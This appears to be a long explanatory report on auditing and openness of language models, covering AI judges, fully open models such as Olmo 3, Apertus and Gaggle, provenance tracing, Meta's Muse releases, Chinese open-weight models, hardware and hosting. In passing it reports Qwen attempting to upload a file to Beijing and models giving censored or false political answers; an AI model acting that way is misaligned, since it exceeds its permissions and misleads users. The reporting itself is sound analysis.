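If the judge makes more errors for some clients than for others, it could create a difference where none exists. In a separate test, CrowdStrike had R1 build a website called "Uyghurs Unchained", and a judge that saw such a name in the code might grade the program more strictly. The 85 hand-scored answers are too few to rule this out, with fewer than one for each of the 121 descriptions. An auditor could remove the client's name before grading and have people score an equal number of programs for each client. The auditor could also try to break into the finished program, which settles many disputes about whether a flaw is real.

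An audit can also miss omissions that its reference model shares. In the Qwen study, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts and also served as the standard for the best possible score, so it was bound to do well. Using one model for both does little harm on a subject like Tiananmen Square, where historians have documented the main events and Qwen's false answers are easy to recognise. It would do more harm on a subject the reference model also avoids. The Oversight Board found that several American models would not write a flyer criticising the king of Thailand. If one of them supplied the facts for an audit of answers about the Thai monarchy, the list might leave out such criticism, and another model could omit it without losing points.

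Using several judges helps, but the errors Kim and colleagues measured suggest that judges from rival companies will still share some mistakes. People should therefore grade a sample too, especially on subjects where the judges might have been trained to be cautious.

A closed judge also makes an audit harder to repeat. The weights of Qwen3-32B will stay the same, but OpenAI or Google can change or retire the models that graded its answers. Casademunt and colleagues published their transcripts along with their code, so others can grade the same answers again, by hand or with a different model. The civic group could similarly keep the model's label for each letter beside the sentence that supports it, so that a volunteer can check the label without using another AI model.

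## Models whose training data is public

Outsiders could not confirm why Qwen tried to upload a file to Beijing, because they would have needed Alibaba's training records. Developers of fully open models publish their training text, code and settings along with the weights. Ai2's Olmo 3 (earlier versions were spelled OLMo), the Swiss model Apertus and the Canadian Gaggle models are all released this way, for quite different purposes.

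### Olmo 3, Apertus and Gaggle

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is an American non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. His fortune paid for much of its early work, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced joint funding for its open models. Ai2 announced the new models that November in the paper *Olmo 3*, and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, followed in December.

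*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 published the exact text it used at each stage, the larger pool it chose from, the code, the training logs and copies of the weights saved during training. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

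Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, presumably mostly with Swiss taxpayers' money. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. The team excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where older datasets already contained their pages. It released the weights, the code and scripts for rebuilding the training data.

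Gaggle, described in *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), is a much smaller model, with about 3 billion parameters. Its one job is to reorder search results so that the most relevant come first. It is the first product of the University of Waterloo's Project Greenhouse, which had support from Canada's natural sciences research council and chips from the country's Digital Research Alliance. The team trained Gaggle on ClimbMix, a public text collection from Nvidia, using eight H100 chips for about 1,600 chip-hours in total. At Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3,200, roughly 1/860 of the cost of the larger Olmo 3 model. The team published the data, code, settings and weights.

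Ai2 compared Olmo 3.1 with other models, including Apertus and two open-weight models of similar size to its own:

| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 96.2 | 36.2 | 95.4 | 87.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 39.0 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 74.6 |
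| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Short factual questions (PopQA) | 30.9 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 30.2 |

Olmo came close to Qwen 3 on most of these tests after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Apertus did badly at mathematics and programming but beat every open-weight model in Ai2's comparison on PopQA. Its developers, who cared more about languages, report that it rivals or surpasses open-weight models on multilingual tests. Each team chose the tests for its own model, so neither comparison is neutral.

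In late 2026 these projects were still active, though their newest models were mostly small. Apertus had a new version with 4 billion parameters. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers with modest computers. Open-weight developers had released far larger models, such as Kimi K3. The most ambitious fully open attempt that Lin and colleagues mention is Marin, which began at Stanford and was training a model with 535 billion parameters in October.

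### Following a model back to its sources

"Fully open" has no settled meaning, so Lin and colleagues wrote a strict definition of what they call a "fully open and sovereign" model. It works like this:

1. Draw a point for everything that training uses or produces, such as a text collection, a set of examples or a set of weights.
2. Draw an arrow for each computation, from everything it used to everything it produced, and attach the code and settings to the arrow.
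3. Start at the finished model and follow the arrows backwards.
4. The model qualifies only if every point and arrow along the way is public and none depends on anything proprietary.

An arrow can start from several points at once, which makes the drawing what mathematicians call a hypergraph. Gaggle needs two arrows:

{ClimbMix} → {base model}

{base model, search examples} → {Gaggle}

The base model passes because anyone can download its training data, ClimbMix, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published the training code. Someone with eight suitable chips could retrain the model, or remove some of the text first and see what changes.

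Lin and colleagues do not apply their test to R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, but it is easy to do:

{DeepSeek's training data} → {R1}

{R1, Perplexity's prompts and answers} → {R1 1776}

The weights of both R1 and R1 1776 are public. However, Perplexity did not disclose the exact source of the replacement answers it used to train R1 1776. Even if it published all of those answers, R1 1776 would still not qualify as a model with public training data, because DeepSeek never released the data used to train R1. Every model built on Qwen or R1 also fails to qualify, since a later developer can be open about its own work without making the original model's training data public.

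Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, calls a small research assistant "fully open", and Ai2 released the assistant's weights, code and data. But Ai2 built it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, according to *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, a Japanese news report reposted by HeadTopics. A reader who sees a model described as "fully open" still has to check which model it was built on.

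The definition doesn't cover whether a published recipe works or whether anyone can afford to use it. It also depends on where the tracing stops. Lin and colleagues admit that it must stop somewhere, since nobody can follow ClimbMix back through every crawler and filter to each person who wrote a web page. They accept well-known public datasets as starting points and call this a judgment.

They also raise the obvious objection that if a dataset can be a trusted starting point, a set of weights could be one too. They answer that people can read individual documents in a dataset and remove the ones they object to, which they cannot do with weights. This is a good answer for documents in the dataset, but it is less helpful for documents that somebody removed before publishing it.

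### Tracing an answer to matching text

Public training data makes it possible to search for the text behind an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, does this for several OLMo models while the user waits. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe searching the 3.2 billion documents used to train one of them, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It uses a sorted index, much as a reader uses an alphabetical one, so it doesn't have to scan every document.
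2. It keeps the passages least likely to be there by chance. For a passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it multiplies how common each token is, p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ), and prefers low results. Long passages with unusual words therefore come first.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage it kept.
4. It sorts those documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted those words and listed training documents that contained them. A user could open a document, read the words in context, usually follow a link to the original web page, and then decide whether to trust the source. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about four and a half seconds per answer.

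The model may not have learned the answer from the displayed page. Many pages give the date of Seattle's Space Needle, and the model could have learned it from any of them, including pages that word it differently. If Ai2 had left the displayed page out of training, the model would probably have written the same sentence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. Matching text can also be wrong, even when many websites repeat it, as they did with the Chinese state media scripts in CulturaX.

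Finding the cause is a separate and harder problem, which *TRAK* (2023) defines as identifying the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. The most direct test is to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model and repeat the question. A university might well pay the few thousand dollars that one such test would cost for a model the size of Gaggle's base, but the test would cost millions for the larger Olmo 3. Some methods estimate influence without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider the classical ones too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

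A failed search doesn't rule out influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source highly, because each new name broke up the matching text. It could presumably miss the source in the same way when a model paraphrases an official statement.

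Apertus's outputs might be especially hard to trace to its training data by searching for exact matches. Its developers used a training method that keeps the model from memorising passages, and they report that it worked even for text the model had seen 128 times. This protects authors from having their work copied, but it probably also leaves fewer matches to find.

### Other companies' models in the training data

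Closed models can help produce a public dataset. Gaggle learned to rank from about 250,000 examples, each pairing a search query with passages that answer it and passages that only appear to. The people who first assembled such examples had sometimes labelled good passages as bad, so the dataset's compilers had one language model look for mistakes and a stronger one confirm them. According to *ARHN* (2026), the two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

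On a strict reading, this is a proprietary dependency, and Gaggle would fail its makers' test. It passes only because dependencies are traced back only to the finished dataset. Lin and colleagues leave open whether text or labels from closed models should disqualify a model. They suspect it matters whether the closed model was used only once or must remain available during training.

OpenAI cannot withdraw labels that people have already downloaded, which gives those people one kind of independence. But if GPT-4o judged the relevance of answers about, say, a trade union oddly, that bias could remain in the labels and affect Gaggle. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), which introduced the dataset, compared both models' judgments with people's on 670 pairs of queries and passages. This is a reasonable check on general accuracy, but probably too small to catch a bias about one subject.

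In its published experiments, the Greenhouse team also trained a version of Gaggle on search examples only from a Microsoft dataset, without the OpenAI corrections. This version ranked results less well than the one trained with the corrections, but still better than plain keyword search. The two sets of examples also differed in size and subject matter, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from leaving out GPT-4o's corrections.

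Text written by models could carry over more from one model to another than labels do. Ai2's post-training collection for Olmo 3 includes model-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. In Naseh and colleagues' distillation experiment, a handful of censored answers was enough to pass on R1's censorship. A developer that trained on another model's mathematics might never notice a few official phrases mixed in with it. Because Ai2 published its collection, outsiders can search it for R1's stock phrases on Taiwan, remove any they find and train the model again, which they cannot do with Qwen.

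### Who chooses the text and the answers

Publishing training data does not make its selection neutral. To build Nvidia's ClimbMix, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, had a large Nvidia model rate a million texts for overall quality, educational value, information and advertising. They trained small classifiers on these ratings and dropped whole groups of documents that scored poorly. They also chose the final mixture of subjects by how well small trial models did on standard reasoning tests.

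Nvidia's choices about training data are sensible for making a capable model, but not obviously for understanding a city. On the scale it used, a textbook chapter on housing law would probably score well and an angry forum post by a tenant who had just lost a flat would probably score badly. Anyone can see how Nvidia selected the data and argue with it, but anyone who wants the forum posts back has to return to larger collections and filter them again.

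Apertus's training data excludes websites that opt out of AI crawling. This is fair to newspapers that block crawlers because they want to be paid, but it could leave official accounts with a larger share of the data, since state news agencies want readers and have no reason to opt out.

Developers also decide which answers to reward. The Apertus team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" and trained the model on controversial topics in a separate stage. People outside Switzerland may wonder why Swiss institutions should decide how a model handles disputes in their countries, especially since the team trained it to converse in 149 languages. They can read the charter and the training code, whereas users of R1 had to infer DeepSeek's rules from the model's refusals. Someone who disagrees with the Apertus team's choices can start from the published version from before this training.

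Governments often support national models to keep talent and profits at home, as Canada's AI strategy did in 2017. A city group investigating public housing might hesitate to use a state-funded model, although nothing suggests that the Swiss or Canadian funders influenced their models' answers. Nvidia has commercial reasons to support Ai2 and give away ClimbMix, since people who train models need chips. It is uncertain whether such funders will pay for the next models.

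### What a small model can do with eight thousand letters

Gaggle cannot write an analysis, hold a conversation or explain how a city allocates housing. Given a query and a passage, it estimates whether the passage is relevant. Its score is

s = ℓ(true) − ℓ(false)

where each ℓ measures how strongly the model favours that word as the next one after "Relevant:". A computer then sorts the passages by score.

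The civic group could ask for letters in which a program seems to have decided a housing application. Ordinary keyword search would find the first hundred candidates, and Gaggle would move the best ones to the top. Researchers measure this with nDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant results nearer the top of the first ten:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

Here gᵢ is the relevance of the result in position i. A result counts in full in first place, half in third and about 29% in tenth. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues averaged it over five collections of web searches and seven more specialised collections, on subjects such as medicine and finance:

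| Method | Parameters | Web searches | Specialised collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | – | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 4 billion | 0.615 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.633 | 0.554 |
| Gaggle | 3 billion | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | undisclosed | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Perfect order of the same results | – | 0.789 | 0.735 |

On web searches, Gaggle achieved about 63% of the improvement that perfect sorting would have, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, achieved about 66%. On the specialised collections, Gaggle achieved 44% and GPT-6.1 Sol 52%. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is hardly large enough to justify sending it confidential housing files.

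Gaggle achieved this even though its base model answered only 49% of MMLU's multiple-choice general-knowledge questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B got 73%. But when the team trained several base models to rank, general knowledge poorly predicted how well they ranked. The best of them, MiniCPM5-2B, only slightly beat Gaggle. Lin and colleagues concede that ranking may be easy for any modern model, which would be good news for a group that needs to rank documents.

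Some evidence suggests that small models suit other kinds of sorting too. Lin and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by Thinking Machines and a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which small models trained on investors' own labels beat frontier models at six information-filtering tasks. The companies reported these results themselves, and they had plenty of expert labels to work with. But in Dunivin's work on scientific articles, a small classifier also did most of the sorting.

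Much of sensemaking is finding the right documents and sorting them, so a group could do much of it with models it can fully inspect. Gaggle could pick out the letters and Olmo 3 could label them, leaving volunteers to decide what the letters mean. But for more open-ended research, Lin and colleagues expect their first complete search systems to combine open parts with a proprietary model that plans the work and writes up the results. They acknowledge that a good ranking model does not prove they can replace the proprietary one.

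Ranking can mislead people because few readers look far down a list. Gaggle can only reorder what keyword search finds, so it may miss a letter that describes an automated decision in unexpected words. It also processes only the first 512 tokens of a passage, so the group would have to split long meeting minutes into pieces. None of the collections used to test it resembles a city's housing files.

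The group can check whether the search missed relevant letters by reading some that it did not recommend. Suppose the group reads the 500 highest-ranked letters and then a random 300 of the other 7,500. If none of the 300 is relevant, the group can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 7,500 are, though that could still be up to 75 letters.

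## Who releases, hosts and can afford to run open-weight models

A civic group that has downloaded Gaggle and Olmo 3 can use them for as long as it keeps the files and a computer that runs them. Lee and colleagues note that critics of open weights complain that a release has no "undo button", because the developer cannot take back a model that helps fraudsters. This also prevents the developer from taking a model away from people investigating a housing office.

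The group has much less say over the next model. Someone must pay to train it and then decide to release its weights, and the group must own a computer powerful enough to run it or find a host that will.

A developer may be able to withdraw permission to use a model even though it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports wide criticism of the licence for Meta's Llama models, both for its restrictions and because it is explicitly revocable. Losing permission would probably worry a newspaper or a hosting company more than it would a few volunteers. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba used for Qwen3, the copyright permission is irrevocable.

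### Meta's changes of policy

Meta began releasing Llama models in 2023, and by 2024 Mark Zuckerberg was the best-known advocate of open weights. On 8 April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, without releasing its weights. Meta offered the model through its app and website, and let selected users build on it in a private preview (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

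Four months later Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark. The same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay criticising American restrictions that he thought benefited foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released them after more than nine weeks, under the name Muse Spark Open.

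| Model | Launch in 2026 | What the public can get | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Answers from Meta's service | None |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Weights, 30 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Weights, 816 billion parameters | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |
| Muse Wonder | By October | No weights | None |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main limit is that a business that takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers the model to others as an online service. The civic group will never reach that figure,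 but a company that hosts models for thousands of customers may well. Meta therefore keeps some influence over who can host Muse Spark Open, whereas DeepSeek's licences have no such revenue threshold.

The published weights also differ from those Meta had been running for its own users. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the company gave the open version additional safety post-training because people would run it without the guardrails that surround Meta's service. The announcement concerns misuse and gives no figures for political requests, so users would have to test for themselves how the model handles them.

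Meta has returned to publishing weights with Muse Spark Open, but it wants to keep its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

These decisions took nothing from people who already had Llama. Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site after the release of Muse Glimmer. But people who had planned their work around the next Llama lost out in April. They had to keep the old one, wait without knowing how long, or switch to another developer.

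### The move to Chinese models

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Over the previous year, Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of all downloads on the site, and American developers' models made up 15.8%. Of the new derivative models published that September, 63% were based on a Chinese model.

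Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person may download a file many times and never run it. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source can record how people use models on their own machines.

Scientific papers are a better guide to what people use for research. Dunivin looked separately at papers that used only one family of models, where the choice of model matters most. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family. Qwen appeared in 22% of them. Llama fell from 12% the year before to 8.6%, and France's Mistral appeared in fewer than 1%.

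Much of this growth came from researchers in China. After adjustment for field and date, 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used open-weight models from other countries twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. Western researchers have therefore moved towards Chinese models much less than the totals suggest, although the models they still prefer include Llama, whose future releases are uncertain.

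### Release rules in Beijing and Washington

Chinese companies release weights partly because it suits their government. According to Homeland Security Newswire, American export controls limit the chips China can buy, while open weights encourage invention at home and spread Chinese models abroad without an export licence. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which gives China an institution for promoting its models.

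The Chinese government has sent mixed signals about how freely developers can keep releasing open models. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, but the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems, and China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. Meinhardt and colleagues also see no guarantee that the government will keep supporting open weights. Such rules could delay or prevent the release of the next Qwen model, but they could do little about copies of the current one in Singapore or Tokyo, except perhaps through the licences of later versions.

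The debate in Washington is about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. A rule against using them in government offices would not affect the civic group. A rule against hosting them would affect it if it relied on an American host, and a rule against distributing them could apply to the sites where people download weights. Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Rakuten's Japanese model and Singapore's Sea-Lion both started from Chinese weights, and an American user may be running a version of a Chinese model that an American company fine-tuned.

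Restrictions on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could also limit who can make small models that people can run at home, since these are often distilled from larger ones. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against competitors who distill their models at large scale. Meta needed nobody's permission to distill Muse Glimmer from its own model, but a university would have no frontier model of its own to use. It could still distill Muse Spark Open under the terms reported by Financial Express.

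### The sale of Hugging Face

Most of the models discussed so far reach the public through Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. As a chipmaker, Nvidia gains when people download and run many different models. But it also develops its own, and as the site's owner it could decide which models visitors see first or what a developer must do to publish there.

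Developers have other ways to distribute weights. Meta also offers Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three are large American companies subject to the same American rules. Users' contributions to Hugging Face would be harder to replace. These include compressed copies of models that fit smaller computers and complaints posted on models' pages, such as one about R1 1776. A group that depends on a model should keep copies of its weights, its licence and the software that runs it.

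### How much memory a model needs

Whether a group can run a model depends first on whether the weights fit in the computer's memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight needs 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can spare. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. These are the requirements for some of the models discussed so far, in gigabytes:

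| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 | 671 | 1,342 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 | 816 | 1,632 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

The real requirements are somewhat higher, because the computer also needs room for the text it is working on and compression rarely stores every weight in exactly 4 bits. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for the compressed versions of that model, lists a 16.8-gigabyte file for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta reports that this compression lowered the average score on 15 common tests by 1%. This suggests that the model kept most of its skills, but rounding the weights of R1 1776 brought back political refusals that would barely affect such an average.

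Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model for the home that runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. By the formula, the weights fit in the two computers' combined memory at 8 bits per weight but not at 16. Few households or civic groups own two such computers, and the pair could not hold Kimi K3 even at 4 bits per weight.

Speed is the other constraint. To produce each token, the computer must read from memory every weight that the calculation uses. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. Apple's chip reads 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the weights take 8 bits each and the two computers work in turn, the upper limit is about

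1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

If the model used all its parameters every time, the limit would be about 1.5.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, about each of the group's 8,000 documents. Muse Spark Open would need at least three days. Meta measured Muse Glimmer at about 50 tokens a second on a recent MacBook and 233 on a fast graphics card, with a small extra model that speeds up the writing. At those speeds, the job would take about 44 hours on the laptop, which a group could leave running over a weekend, or nine and a half hours on the graphics card, plus the time for reading the documents. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Muse Glimmer for private work such as document analysis.

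People who own the hardware can still face other obstacles. Lee and colleagues found that the difficulty of learning to use local models discouraged people, because the software comes from many separate projects that don't always work together. Members of the forum they studied also found proprietary models better in some languages, which matters to a group whose council doesn't write its minutes in English.

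### What a host can change or record

Someone who wants to use the largest models will usually have to rent. The group can rent a whole machine and install the weights itself, or it can send its questions to a company that already runs the model. These arrangements give it different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the exact weights | Who could read the documents | Who can end the service |
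|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own computer | The group | The group | The group |
| A rented machine | The group | The group and possibly the machine's owner | The machine's owner |
| A company's hosted model | The host | The host | The host |

A host that runs a published model can still change the answers in ways the customer does not see. It can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, or add filters or hidden instructions. It can replace the model with a later version under a similar name. Tan and colleagues report that outside researchers who test hosted models often cannot verify which version they are using, or whether it matches the one ordinary customers get.

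The host can also record every question. Letters refusing people a flat contain names, addresses and perhaps details of illness or debt. The host may promise not to keep the letters, but the group can't easily check. Removing names before sending the letters would help, but the rest of a letter may still identify the applicant.

Open weights make it easier to detect a bad host and switch to another. Meta names seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so a customer who distrusts one can move to another without changing models. The group can also send the same hundred letters to two hosts and compare the labels, or repeat the test on the same host every month. Answers vary a little between runs, so only a clear shift would suggest that somebody had changed something. Customers of a closed model can also notice a change over time, but they usually have no unaltered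 copy for comparison.

### How a copy ages

Muse Glimmer's training data ends on 4 January 2026, seven months before Meta released it. This matters less for work on documents, because the group can give the model new decisions and laws. The model will do worse when it has to notice something unprompted. For example, if the city moves its housing decisions to an agency founded in 2027, the model may not recognise the agency's name in a letter, and nobody will think to explain it.

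The software around a model changes as well. Muse Glimmer will not load in versions of llama.cpp released before August 2026. A future version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, could drop support for Muse Glimmer, so the group should keep the program along with the weights. Old copies of the model also miss repairs, because developers cannot alter a copy on someone's computer. Meta found that an early version of the file could insert conflicting instructions about how long the model should reason, and advised people to download it again.

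An old copy also falls behind newer models in ability. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users of open models tend to switch whenever a newer one performs better. How far the newest open models trail closed ones depends on the measure and the date. A ranking of 4 December 2025, based on users' votes between pairs of answers, listed the best Chinese open models as tied for first place with the leading closed ones because their scores were so close. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings. They put more trust in indexes that combine many tests, such as Epoch AI's, which also showed Chinese models catching up. Developers of both open and closed models have released many more since.

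More recently, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a service in August 2026 and published the open version about two months later. By then it also had Muse Spark 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder. Two months is a short wait for a group with old housing files, but Meta chose the delay, and it may never release Muse Wonder's weights.

### Public funding and competition

Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI needs public institutions because it lacks the condition that made open-source software work, which was that anyone with an ordinary computer could use, improve and share a program like Linux. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, and running it for many people costs money every day. They compare open-source AI to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything.

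They add that companies improve their models by learning from customers' conversations. Developers of open models learn little this way when people run the models separately and do not pool their experience. The privacy that makes a local model attractive to the civic group also keeps the model's developer from finding out where it fails.

They propose public funding for data, training and hosting, with universities, national laboratories or other publicly accountable bodies running the models. They also want companies to commit to openness, voluntarily or by law. The paper is openly advocacy, and Tan is affiliated with a group called the Public AI Network. Its warning that companies like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time nevertheless describes 2026 quite well.

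Public projects have a mixed record so far. BLOOM, an early open model intended to match the GPT models of its day, was trained on a French public supercomputer. Later European projects produced models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, but Tan and colleagues concede that these efforts spread the available computing too thinly for any of them to build a frontier model. Apertus shows that a public project can publish its data and cover many languages, though it trails commercial models in mathematics and programming.

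The opposing view is that competition already keeps developers releasing open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models, from start-ups to university laboratories. Their success put pressure on other developers to do the same. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, released weights in June 2025. Alibaba also loosened its licences, limiting some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research but letting anyone use and modify Qwen3. When Meta held back its weights in April 2026, users had plenty of other models to choose from, and Meta returned to open releases within four months.

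This is good evidence that somebody will publish a capable model next year, but weaker evidence about the year after. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that releasing weights will be profitable in the long run, and many of the suppliers answer to the Chinese government, so a change in its policy could affect a dozen of them at once.

Competing companies also build the models they want to promote. Meta built both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open mainly for coding and computer tasks. A company has less reason to build a model around Finnish council minutes, or to publish its training data so that critics can search it. Public money seems more useful for this neglected work than for competing with Meta and Alibaba to build the largest model.

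Hosting may be the cheapest way for a public body to start, because it could run weights that someone else has already paid to train. A university could offer a large open model to local groups, state exactly which file it runs and publish its rules on keeping records. As the host, it would still be able to read what people send. A group investigating its own city's housing office would be wise to avoid a service that the city runs or pays for.
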